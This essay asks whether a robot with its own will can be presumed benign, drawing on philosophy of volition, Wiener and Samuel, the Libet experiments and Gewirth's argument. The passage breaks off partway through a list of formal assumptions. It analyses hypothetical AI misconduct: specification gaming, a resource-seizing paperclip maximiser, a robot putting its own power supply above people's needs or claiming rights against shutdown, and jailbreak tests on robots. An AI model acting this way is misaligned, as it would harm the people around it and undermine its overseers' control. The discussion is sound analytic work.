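# Can a robot with a will of its own be assumed benign toward people and the human species?

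## What is a volitional robot, and what would it mean for one to be benign?

A volitional robot is a machine with a body that sets at least some of its own goals and acts on them without step-by-step instruction. Around 2006, the cognitive scientist George Chadderdon, in *Assessing Machine Volition*, traced the question of whether an artefact can have a will back through *Frankenstein* and the golems of Jewish folklore to the Greek myths of Pygmalion and Prometheus. Some of these stories also raise a practical worry about whether people can live safely beside what they have made.

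Many people expect that a robot with a will of its own could be assumed benign, for different reasons. Some hold that a machine has no real will, others that a sufficiently rational being would see for itself that it ought to behave well. Another common reason is that greed and aggression come from evolution, which robots never went through. Engineers tend to trust built-in rules or teaching the machine human values. To judge these reasons, we first need to define "volitional" and "benign", because each word has several meanings and a robot can fit one without fitting another.

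### Automatic, autonomous, volitional

Suppose a family buys a robot to look after their flat. The simplest kind is automatic. At ten each morning it pushes a vacuum cleaner along a stored route, and when its bumper touches a chair leg, it backs off and turns. Its makers fixed both what it does and how.

With better software in the same body, the robot can be left alone after the family tells it to keep the kitchen clean. It works out whether to start with the floor or the dishes, which cloth to use and whether to move the chairs. It is now autonomous, in that it chooses how to reach a goal the family set.

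After some months, the robot starts looking after the grandmother's houseplants, though nobody asked it to. It waters them, turns them to the light, puts off the vacuuming when one looks sickly, and shuts the dog out of the living room because the dog digs in the pots. This robot is volitional because it has chosen its goal as well as how to pursue it.

The boundary is harder to find in practice than in the story. A robot told to clean the kitchen may need to dry the floor, and to keep the floor dry it may need to mend the tap, so any competent autonomous robot will set itself goals that nobody mentioned. Philosophers call a goal instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else, and final if the agent wants it for its own sake. The two robots behave identically until somebody tests which kind of goal watering the plants is. The family could do this by explaining that the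 plants have nothing to do with keeping the flat nice. If the robot then loses interest, the goal was instrumental, and if it goes on watering them at night, the goal was probably final.

### What counts as having a will

Chadderdon gives the most permissive definition of volition, "the capacity for adaptive decision-making", where "adaptive" means only that the system picks behaviour that tends to meet its goals. On this view volition comes in degrees, and the accompanying scale has four main levels.

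| Level | What the system has | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goals, though it may move by itself or react to its surroundings | Rocks, clocks, running car engines |
| 1 | Built-in goals, which may switch with circumstances | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles, the ghosts in Pac-Man |
| 2 | Learning, then short-term memory, then long-term memory, then weighing up actions before trying them | Animals that learn preferences, remember and plan a route |
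| 3 | Social signals, then handling objects, then language, then writing | Dogs, apes, humans |

Each step within a level has a yes-or-no question, such as whether the system acts without obvious outside prompting, or whether it develops new habits of approach and avoidance over time. A rater starts at the bottom and stops at the first No. This works tolerably well for animals, but machines don't acquire abilities in the order that animals did. Chadderdon concedes that a chess program could arguably be classed with rocks, since it often sits idle until someone presses a key.

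The scale also fails in the other direction. Raptis and Karamanos (2016), in *An Artificial Volition Architecture for Autonomous Robotics*, pointed out that robot arms can pick things up, a skill near the top of the scale, but have few of the other abilities it measures. They moved that question down the scale and replaced it with a stricter one, whether the agent tries to escape captivity. In their view, an observer can be sure that an agent has a will only when it resists someone else's. This is a bad definition for judging whether volitional robots are benign, because a robot could prove that it had a will only by resisting someone, and one that lived contentedly among people could never prove it.

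The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires (intentional agency), it must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it (alternative possibilities), and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does (causal control). A robot that waters the plants has causal control if it would not have watered them without the intention to do so, and would still have watered them with that intention in slightly different circumstances, such as with the watering can on another shelf.

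To check the conditions, List borrows a method from Daniel Dennett and looks at which explanation of the system works best. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a mechanical description is simpler than saying it believes the room is cold, and explains just as much. Neither does the chess computer, which one can describe as a rule that maps each position on the board to the next. But if a system is so complex that nobody can explain its behaviour in practice except by citing its goals and options, the reasoning for saying that people make choices applies to it too (whether people really have free will is a separate dispute). Its circuits can be deterministic, because List locates the alternatives at the level where we describe an agent choosing, above the logic gates. It doesn't have to be conscious either. A system that acts only when prompted can still choose while it is running, much as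 a hibernating animal remains an agent despite long pauses.

These conditions don't address where a robot's goals come from. A robot that got all its goals from the family could meet all three if choosing how to pursue them was complicated enough. So both the merely autonomous robot and the one that chose to take up gardening would pass List's test.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied this framework in 2025 to agents that run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. Developers build such an agent by wrapping the language model in a larger system that lets it observe, reflect and plan over long periods (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Martela's two cases were Voyager, a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have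 Free Will?*, he argues that the only workable way to explain either of them is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and says that it implies nothing about consciousness.

Voyager is a more useful case than Spitenik, which is fictional and can only show what the concept would cover. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes the code to carry it out and keeps the code that works. But its developers gave it a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible. The goals it sets itself therefore serve a purpose its developers chose, which puts it closer to the robot mending the tap than to the robot with the plants. It is less clear whether that difference matters for safety, because a long chain of self-chosen steps can lead to outcomes the designers never pictured, regardless of who set the original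 purpose.

None of these machines would meet the standard for a person in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He argued that animals and small children have desires, but a person also has desires about his desires, and wants some of them, and not others, to move him to act. An unwilling addict, for example, craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls an addict who doesn't care which desire prevails a wanton. By this standard the household robot is a wanton, however devoted it is to the plants, unless it also cares whether that devotion moves it to act. Meeting the standard would not obviously make a robot safer. A robot that could disown its desires might disown a harmful one, but it might equally disown the considerate ones its makers had trained into it.

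In *Robots That Have Free Will*, Parisi distinguishes humanoid robots, which must do what we want, from human robots, which are built to help science understand people and must do what they themselves want. A human robot would predict the consequences of an action, judge them good or bad, and act only if it judged them good. It would also need a language in which to reason with itself. It would develop its judgment through evolution and learning, including learning from others. Its standard of good would be its own, and nothing in Parisi's account ties that standard to what is good for the people nearby. Parisi expects robots of this kind to cause people more serious problems than today's robots do.

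A workable definition of volition, between List's and Frankfurt's, is the capacity to choose among possible actions for purposes that the agent holds as its own. To meet this definition, an agent needs more than skill in choosing means, but it need not be conscious or have higher-order desires.

### Where robots stand in late 2026

Language models now direct physical bodies. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions in words into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called it the company's most capable model of that type. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) described its trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the workflow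 while another moved the arms and hands, and 96% of attempts succeeded.

Homes are messier than production lines. In July the previous model could already walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up, but The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, the new model succeeds in 75% of attempts to take down a hanging cup, up from 29%, and in 52% of attempts to sweep rubbish into a dustpan, up from zero.

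General-purpose language models can also do some of this work. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave leading models control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks, with practice episodes beforehand. A month earlier, the firm had previewed its work with physical robot arms in its lab. A model's performance depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot's body. In earlier tests by the AI company Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance.

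The Mercedes robots are at most autonomous rather than volitional, since people chose the brackets, the bins and the order. They might reach only Level 1 on Chadderdon's scale, the same level as the Pac-Man ghosts, because nothing in the published account shows them forming new habits during a shift. That ranking is odd for a machine that handles objects and follows instructions in words, which suggests that the scale measures the wrong thing here. A language model that supervises a robot through a long and varied task arguably meets List's conditions while the task lasts. None of these robots has shown a final goal that nobody gave it, let alone the attitude toward its own desires that Frankfurt required.

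The most volitional systems, such as Voyager, have mostly been software, while the most capable robot bodies have mostly been used to carry out human instructions. Nothing fundamental prevents combining the two. *AI Wellbeing* notes that the technology for giving language agents a physical setting exists.

### Three things "benign" can mean

Having a will, in any of these senses, does not determine how a robot treats people. "AI has no moral compass unless it is programmed to have one," Martela said in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Doing what people want is also a poor definition of benign, since Spitenik could perfectly obey whoever ordered the killing.

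In ordinary speech, a benign robot might be one that doesn't intend harm, one that doesn't cause any, or one that actively cares for people. It might be benign towards each person it deals with or towards humanity as a whole. The household robot can meet almost any of these standards while failing another.

| What the household robot does | Aims at harm? | Does serious harm? | Cares for people? |
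|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks plant pots against the fire door, where the light is best, and the family cannot get out | No | Yes | No |
| Wants to injure the lodger but never gets the chance | Yes | No | No |
| Tends its plants and keeps out of everyone's way | No | No | No |
| Hides the grandmother's shoes so that she cannot go out and fall | No | Arguably, to her freedom | Yes |
| Gets its owner antibiotics for every cold, as ten million identical robots do | No | Little to the owner, much to the species as bacteria grow resistant | Yes |

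The lodger's case shows why a clean record isn't enough to call a robot benign. The record depends partly on luck and opportunity, while "benign" is a claim about what the robot would do in situations that haven't come up yet. The fire door shows why good intentions aren't enough either. That case is probably more important for a volitional robot, because people will keep getting in the way of a machine that has its own projects.

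The most useful definition is that a robot is benign if it neither aims to harm people nor causes serious harm while pursuing something else. The indifferent gardener meets this definition. Active care would be a higher standard, but the example of the grandmother's shoes suggests that it isn't always a safer one. Her case also depends on what counts as harm, and people disagree about that. A robot could be benign toward every person it serves but not toward the species, as in the antibiotics example.

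### Presuming, having evidence, having a guarantee

A passenger who boards a bus presumes that the driver is benign without knowing anything about that driver in particular. This is reasonable because the presumption rests on driving tests, the driver's own wish to arrive alive, and many earlier journeys with other human drivers. Presuming that a volitional robot is benign likewise means treating it as benign before there is any specific evidence about it. Most of what supports the presumption about the driver is missing for the robot, so the presumption needs other support. If that support turns out to be weak, the presumption is unsupported, but this doesn't show that the robot is dangerous.

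Evidence is information about the robot itself, or about others built like it, and there can be more or less of it. The 96% figure from the Mercedes trial is evidence of competence, but 凤凰网科技 noted that DeepMind hadn't disclosed the number of attempts. If there were 25 attempts, one of them failed, and a standard 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 20%. With 2,500 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 3.3% to 4.8%. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether a failure meant a dropped bracket or a crushed hand. 智东西 quoted an online commenter who said that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

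Evidence that a volitional robot is benign also has to cover what it would do for its own purposes. Along with the new model, DeepMind published a test of hundreds of harmful requests, disguised as innocent ones, that people might use to talk a robot out of its safety limits. 凤凰网科技 reported that the company's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The result is encouraging about robots that malicious people try to misuse, but it is very little evidence of how a robot would pursue a purpose of its own when no malicious person is involved.

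A guarantee is stricter than either. It is a justified statement, by proof or with a stated probability, that a robot will not cause a given harm under given conditions. "In a flat like this one, the chance that this robot seriously injures somebody is below one in ten million per hour of use" would qualify if somebody could justify the number. "This robot is safe" is too vague to qualify. An engineer might be able to justify such a number for an automatic vacuum cleaner, because its route, motor and weight stay the same. For a volitional robot, the conditions include what the robot wants, which the robot can change after the engineer has assessed it.

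## Is a machine safe because it has no will of its own?

If an engineer could show that a robot wants nothing, the engineer would not have to worry about what it might come to want. Many people think this needs little proof. They reason that a machine does what its makers built it to do, so it can't turn on anyone. Two pioneers of computing argued over this reasoning in *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

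The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored every legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and played the move with the highest score. It periodically reviewed the record of past games and changed the weights to favour the factors associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

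Wiener thought such machines would be hard to supervise as well as to predict. They work much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. An off switch is of little use if the operator can't tell when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

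Samuel replied that September. In the extracts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and does not possess a will. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, went on to call the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Set out in steps, his case runs roughly like this:

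1. Apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.
2. So any intention a machine seems to have is its programmer's, or follows from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules.
3. To have a will is to have intentions of one's own.
4. So a machine has no will.
5. Only something with a will of its own could threaten the people who made it.
6. So machines are no threat to people.

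Samuel stated that nothing comes out of a machine unless people put it in, that the intentions are the programmer's, and that machines have no will. The definition of a will and the claim that only a will is dangerous are reconstructions of what he left unstated, but without them his reply would not have answered Wiener.

"Put in" can mean two things here. Samuel certainly put in the method by which his program changed its weights, and in that sense everything it did came from him. But he didn't foresee the weights it would arrive at. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener pointed out that a designer who had foreseen all his machine's new habits would have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period Samuel lost to his rather consistently. (Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and learned to win again with practice, whereas Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*,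 reported that the program still beat him consistently.)

For safety, whether a robot's makers can predict its behaviour matters more than whether that behaviour came from them. Knowing that everything their robot does came from its makers doesn't help a family if the makers can't say what it will do next. Developers of language models can predict even less, because they don't write out the rules of behaviour at all. Training on text sets billions of numbers in the model, and the developers find out afterwards what it does.

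### The part of the argument that is about people

Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that man's will is an illusion and his actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to find both absurd, but many serious people have believed that human action is mechanical. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, told Burck that man is no more or less determinate than a computer. They said that genes program him at birth, and that his talents and traits then depend on how he absorbs experience.

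People don't choose their genes or their upbringing, so if an intention stops being one's own whenever it comes from somewhere else, people may have no intentions of their own either. In that case, beings without wills of their own have committed every murder and fought every war, and the lack of such a will is no evidence that a being is harmless. If an intention can be a person's own despite having causes, then a robot's intention might be its own too, even though a programmer is among the causes. Samuel's argument works only if people, unlike machines, have a will that isn't just the product of causes they didn't choose.

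Samuel allowed one apparent exception, telling Burck that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. He expected that people would first have to understand how the brain's cells connect, and that as they understood thinking better, they would also get better at controlling the machine. This concession makes his claim partly about what engineers can build, not only about what a machine is. His forecast has held up poorly in one respect, because developers have built machines that converse, plan and direct robots without copying the brain or first working out how thinking works. They have gained the ability without the understanding that Samuel expected would bring control.

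### Experiments on the human will

Experiments can partly answer whether people have the kind of will that Samuel needed. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet tried to find out whether a conscious decision starts a voluntary movement. Researchers already knew that a slow electrical change, the readiness potential, appears on the scalp up to a second or more before a person makes an unprompted movement.

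Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, got usable data from five students. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, let it go round once, and then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever the urge came. Afterwards, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes recorded the brain and the arm muscle, and a computer averaged the brain recordings over 40 flicks. To check that the students could time their own experiences this way, the researchers also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random moments. The times they reported for the pulses were off by only about 50 milliseconds.

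Libet, in *Do We Have Free Will?*, later gave these average timings:

| Time before the muscle became active | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1,050 ms | The readiness potential began, if the person had roughly planned when to move |
| 550 ms | The readiness potential began, if the movement was spontaneous |
| 200 ms | The person first felt the wish to move (150 ms after correction for the timing error) |
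| 50 ms | The rest of the brain could no longer stop the movement |

Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person knows about it. He did not conclude that free will is an illusion, because he thought a person could still cancel the movement in the roughly 100 milliseconds between the conscious wish and the point of no return. In a separate test, people who got ready to move at a set time but cancelled at the last moment still showed a large readiness potential.

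One objection is that the veto itself might begin unconsciously. Libet proposed that it may not need to, but he offered no positive evidence, only the observation that no experiment ruled this out. His proposal is also hard to reconcile with his earlier finding that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of anything.

If Libet was right about the veto, his result still weakens Samuel's argument, because the only free will it leaves is the power to stop an action. A robot without free will would still have whatever processes start its movements, but it could not veto them.

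In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. Activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, they suggested, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics* gives the formal name of the model, a leaky stochastic accumulator. Over a short time step Δt, the activity *x* changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δt + random noise

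where *I* is a weak, steady push (the student has, after all, agreed to move at some point) and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. According to *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States*, this simple model fits the brain recordings well.

The smooth build-up then comes largely from the averaging. Suppose someone films waves on a beach, notes each time the water reaches a towel, and averages the recordings of the water level in the seconds before each of those times. The average will climb steadily, but the start of the climb doesn't mark a point after which the water was bound to reach the towel. Likewise, the start of the readiness potential need not be the moment when the brain decided.

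The group also tested a prediction of the model. They had people press a button at will, but sometimes played a sound that called for an immediate press. If brain activity wanders, people should respond fastest when the sound comes while the activity happens to be near the threshold. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the fast responses did follow a slow negative drift that had begun well before the sound, when the person could not have been preparing for it. On this account, most of Libet's gap disappears, because the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes is close to the time when people report becoming aware of it.

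Later work has mostly made the original reading harder to defend. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explored a more realistic version of the model in which each random fluctuation resembles the ones just before it, as in real brains. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the potential shifts in the negative direction on only about two-thirds of single trials and in the positive direction on the rest, although the person moves every time. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's students had consciously decided to flick their wrists when they agreed to the experiment, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

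*Probing for intentions* describes the signal's meaning as still contested, decades after its discovery. The paper presents evidence that the early part of the signal does not reflect awareness of getting ready to move, but that is compatible with both Libet's view and Schurger's, since Libet held that the early preparation was unconscious.

Neither interpretation gives Samuel much support. In Libet's, an unconscious process starts the act. In Schurger's, the act starts when noise crosses a threshold, and a programmer could easily build that into a robot with a random number generator. Nothing in the experiments looks like something extra that people supposedly have and machines lack, though they don't prove that human will is entirely mechanical.

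Libet's task also tested a rather odd kind of action, since nobody has a reason to flick a wrist now rather than two seconds later. *Action fluency and conscious intention* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of volition, and describes one proposal that treats it as a cluster of features: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous or new, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The wrist movements were spontaneous, but people had almost no reason to make them when they did. A family with a robot in their flat would most want to know its reasons for acting.

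### Could a mechanism have a will?

*Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020) describes two scientists who think the will is an illusion. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that the feeling of having caused one's own action is a story people put together afterwards. Henri Atlan called free will a "necessary illusion", because people have to act as if their decisions made a difference in a world where everything is already determined. If they are right, neither robots nor people have a will, and since people still harm each other, lacking a will would not make a robot safe.

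Compatibilists accept that human actions have causes, perhaps all the way back, but say that people can still act from their own will. A person does so if her reasons are among the causes in the right way, so that she would have acted differently had she seen good reason to. On this view, certain mechanisms have a will, and whether a robot has one depends on how it is organised. If the household robot would stop watering the grandmother's plants on learning that they were plastic, it is responding to reasons, and many compatibilists would have trouble explaining why that is not at least a simple will. Feltz and colleagues defend a related position, in which language allows people to represent future states of the world and act on them. They are not full compatibilists, because they also say that free behaviour is not entirely determined.

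Samuel's side can reply that nobody designed the grandmother's love of plants, whereas a programmer may have designed the robot's, and a purpose that somebody deliberately installed seems less one's own than one that grew from undirected causes. This reply has some force against compatibilism if a programmer chose the purpose, but much less if the purpose emerged from training and surprised everyone involved. In either case, it bears mainly on whether the robot deserves credit or blame, but a family trapped behind a blocked fire door is in the same danger whoever the purpose belongs to.

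The remaining possibility is that people have a will outside ordinary causes. Libet's veto would be an example if it has no unconscious origin. If people do have such a will, Samuel's conclusion that machines have none would stand, at least for machines that work as computers do. To conclude that those machines are safe, he would still need the claim that only something with a will can be a threat.

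### Harm without a will

Wiener's best examples involve no will. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the parents £200. Wiener took the lesson to be that magic grants what a person asks for, regardless of what they meant or should have asked for. He expected learning machines to do the same.

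Wiener gave two examples of machines that do harm by following their instructions. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second, more serious example, an army trains a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It couldn't train the machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to use war games, and if the scoring left out national survival, the machine might achieve a winning score even though the country was destroyed. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener had already warned in an unpublished 1949 essay that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked.

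Everything Samuel wrote about machines is true in these examples. The factory does only what its owner put into it, and that is why the owner goes bankrupt. Samuel offered this property of machines as reassurance, but here it is one of the causes of the harm.

Samuel never came to share Wiener's later fears, which he called "largely unjustified" in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers (Samuel, 1981). He objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" and quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that the danger of machines lies in their embodying our own stupidities and shortcomings, and not in any independent will. The two men were closer than their quarrel suggests, because both located the fault in people. Samuel treated that as a reason to stop worrying about the machine, but this follows only if people can be relied on to notice their mistakes in time.

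Today's language models interpret requests less literally than Wiener expected. A model asked for a plan to raise £200 will treat the request as ruling out plans that kill the user's son, even if the user doesn't say so. The difficulty has moved from how the request is worded to what training rewards. What training rewards may differ from what anyone wanted, in ways that are harder to spot than a condition missing from a request.

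Jim Davies argued in *Nature* in 2016 that preventing a machine from becoming conscious would not necessarily prevent it from being able to do harm, so many people are mistaken to base their fear or reassurance on consciousness. Viruses have neither consciousness nor intelligence, and they kill people. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips might seize the world's resources to do so, whether or not it was aware of anything. The virus example shows that harm doesn't require a mind, but it doesn't show that elaborate, planned harm is possible without consciousness. Davies grants that nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether complex thought needs it.

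He also suggests that a conscious machine might be safer than one without consciousness. People hold back from cruelty partly because they feel something of what the victim feels, and a machine that felt nothing would lack that restraint. This is speculative, and it depends on the machine having fellow feeling as well as consciousness, since plenty of conscious people are cruel. But it is at least as plausible as the common assumption that machines become dangerous when they become conscious. The psychologist Ulric Neisser similarly told Burck in 1964 that if machines really thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. He worried instead about people letting shallowly motivated machines make social and military decisions.

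Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, also deny that the risk requires a malevolent consciousness. They say it comes from a process that pursues objectives more intelligently than the humans who specified them, with effects that people might not be able to predict or reverse. They credit Wiener with stating the problem in 1960.

Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, starts from regulators, the mechanisms by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature within limits. Each regulator contains a model of what it regulates, and together these models make up the system's self-representation. Pivovarov argues that the properties people fear in machines depend on how this self-representation is structured, how it connects to the system's goals and how designers define the regulators, and don't follow directly from intelligence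 or even consciousness. The household robot needs some model of its own battery. This model is harmless if the robot uses it only to decide when to go back to the charger, but if staying charged outranks everything else, the robot might take the socket that the grandmother's oxygen machine needs.

This distinction is useful, but so far it is only a proposal. The theory is conceptual, with no new data, and Pivovarov leaves the design principles for safe machines to future work. The distinction also can't fully explain what makes a machine dangerous, because Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner with little or no model of itself.

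Few human deaths are deliberate. In every year from 1990 to 2019, suicide accounted for less than 2% of deaths worldwide and homicide for less than 1%. Conflict and terrorism together stayed below 1% in all but one of those years. Taking the will out of a system would therefore remove very little of what kills people. These figures are an imperfect comparison for robots, since most of the other deaths come from disease. Road traffic is a closer match. Crashes kill more people each year than murderers do, and very few of the drivers meant any harm.

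Still, someone who intends harm can keep trying after a first attempt fails, as a burglar who finds the door locked will try the window. Most accidents don't persist in this way, so it would be reasonable to fear a robot with a will more than one with a loose bolt. But a machine can also keep trying without a will of its own, because it needs only a goal, which can be somebody else's. A heat-seeking missile, which is near the bottom of Chadderdon's scale of volition, corrects its course when its target turns.

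### What the absence of a will would secure

Establishing that a robot had no purposes of its own would be useful. Such a robot would not bear a grudge against a lodger, or take up gardening and block a fire door with its pots. Its goals would stay as an engineer had found them unless a person changed them, so a guarantee of its safety would be easier to justify. After an accident, investigators could look for the cause among the people who built, instructed or maintained it.

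The robot could still be dangerous in most of the ways Wiener described. It would carry out a cruel order as readily as a kind one. If told to keep the floors dry, it might shut off the water to the sprinklers before anyone could object. If it learned from experience, its methods could change after the engineer had left, even though its goals stayed the same.

Even the limited reassurance in Samuel's argument doesn't extend to a volitional robot, because such a robot has purposes of its own by definition. At most, the argument could show that nobody will ever build one. To apply it to an actual robot, someone would have to show that the robot has no will, and researchers can't agree on what a will is or whether people have one. This would be hardest to show for a robot that plans its own day and can explain its choices, which is the robot people would most want to be sure about.

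## Would a machine that reasons well be moral for that reason?

Samuel thought machines were safe because they had no purposes of their own. Some philosophers have argued nearly the opposite, that a being with its own purposes must respect everyone else's if it reasons well. If they are right, having a will is itself a reason to presume that a robot is benign, and robots become safer as they reason better.

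The American philosopher Alan Gewirth published the most developed version of this argument in *Reason and Morality* in 1978. He wanted a moral principle that nobody could reject just by having different tastes or a different upbringing, so he assumed only that somebody is acting for a purpose. He called any being that acts voluntarily for purposes, or can come to do so, a "prospective purposive agent", and a robot with a will of its own seems to be one.

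In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, argued that no physical lock could hold machines that reason as well as people or better, but he hoped that logic could. Mathematicians have proved that no machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai proposed to turn Gewirth's argument into an equally firm proof that would bind machines to morality in the same way.

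### From a purpose to a right

Suppose a robot decides, without being asked, to dig a canal. Kornai summarizes the argument in seven steps, numbered as they are in a longer version.

| Step | General form | The canal robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I act voluntarily for some purpose | I am digging a canal because I chose to |
| 2 | That purpose is good, by my own standard | The canal is worth having |
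| 3 | I need freedom and well-being to act at all | I can't dig, or do anything else, if somebody locks me up or cuts my power |
| 4 | So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods | Whatever else I want, I can't do without them |
| 5 (disputed) | So I have a claim right to them, even if nobody else does | Others ought not to lock me up or cut my power |
| 9 (disputed) | Other agents have a claim right to theirs | So does the farmer whose field is on my route |
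| 13 | Every agent has this right | So do the villagers downstream, and all other agents |

A claim right puts a duty on other people, as a lender's right to repayment puts a duty on the borrower. "Good" in step 2 has no moral meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who considers his burglary good in the minimal sense that he sets out to do it. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being starts with life and health, and also includes keeping what one has and being able to develop one's abilities. For a robot, well-being presumably means a charged battery, working joints and an intact memory.

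The conclusion supports what Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency, that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents as well as its own. The principle also requires an agent to help others when they can't secure their own freedom or well-being and the agent can help without a comparable loss to itself. A robot that accepted the principle couldn't flood the farmer's house, and it would have to pull a drowning child out of the canal.

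The first four steps are fairly easy to grant. Step 5 is harder, because it moves from needing something to having a right to it. Gewirth argued that the robot can't accept losing its freedom, so it must hold that others should not take it away, which amounts to claiming a right. But the robot can want to keep its power supply, and even guard the cable, without thinking that a person who cuts it has done anything wrong. Similarly, a shopkeeper needs customers to stay in business but doesn't conclude that people have a duty to come in. Gewirth could answer that the shopkeeper can find other work, whereas no agent can stop needing freedom. Even so, an inescapable need doesn't obviously create a duty for anyone else.

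Step 9 moves from my right to yours. The robot claims its right simply because it is an agent with purposes. The farmer is one too, so according to Gewirth the robot contradicts itself if it claims the right and denies it to the farmer. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, a 2024 article on this part of the argument, notes that this move has attracted much of the criticism. Up to this step the right is only prudential, meaning that the robot claims it to protect its own interests. Consistency does oblige the robot to admit that the farmer has an equally good reason to claim a right. But the robot may not have to act on the farmer's reason, just as a runner can admit that her rival has as much reason to want to win and still not slow down.

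The order of the steps matters for safety. A robot that accepted the argument as far as step 5 but rejected step 9 would believe that it had a right to its power supply and that nobody had any rights against it. It would probably be more dangerous than a robot that had never gone through the argument.

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* also asks why an agent should claim a right to what agents in general need, rather than to what its own project needs, such as concrete. Critics have discussed this question less. The article argues that prudence makes an agent identify with the role of an agent in general. This is plausible for people, who have many purposes and expect to acquire more. But a robot whose only final goal was the canal might value its freedom only as a means of digging. If a reliable contractor offered to finish the canal on condition that the robot was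 switched off, the robot would lose nothing it cared about by agreeing.

Philosophers have disagreed about Gewirth's argument as a whole since it appeared. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error, and replies that he hopes to show exactly this, because more competent machines would then behave better. Kai Nielsen thought the central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the only task left was to find the mistake. Kornai wanted to replace such disputes with a formal proof.

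### What the computer checked

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, the logicians Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) wrote out Gewirth's argument for Isabelle, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines and stated assumptions. Ordinary logic has no symbols for "ought" or "I", so they had to combine a logic of obligation with one for words whose meaning depends on who is speaking. They added a stronger version in April 2019.

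Their assumptions, in plain words, were roughly these:

- Whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent.
- If the agent needs something to reach a good purpose, that thing is good for it too.
- An agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, and can either have them or lack them.
- If something is possible, it ought to be the case on condition that it is necessarily good for an agent.
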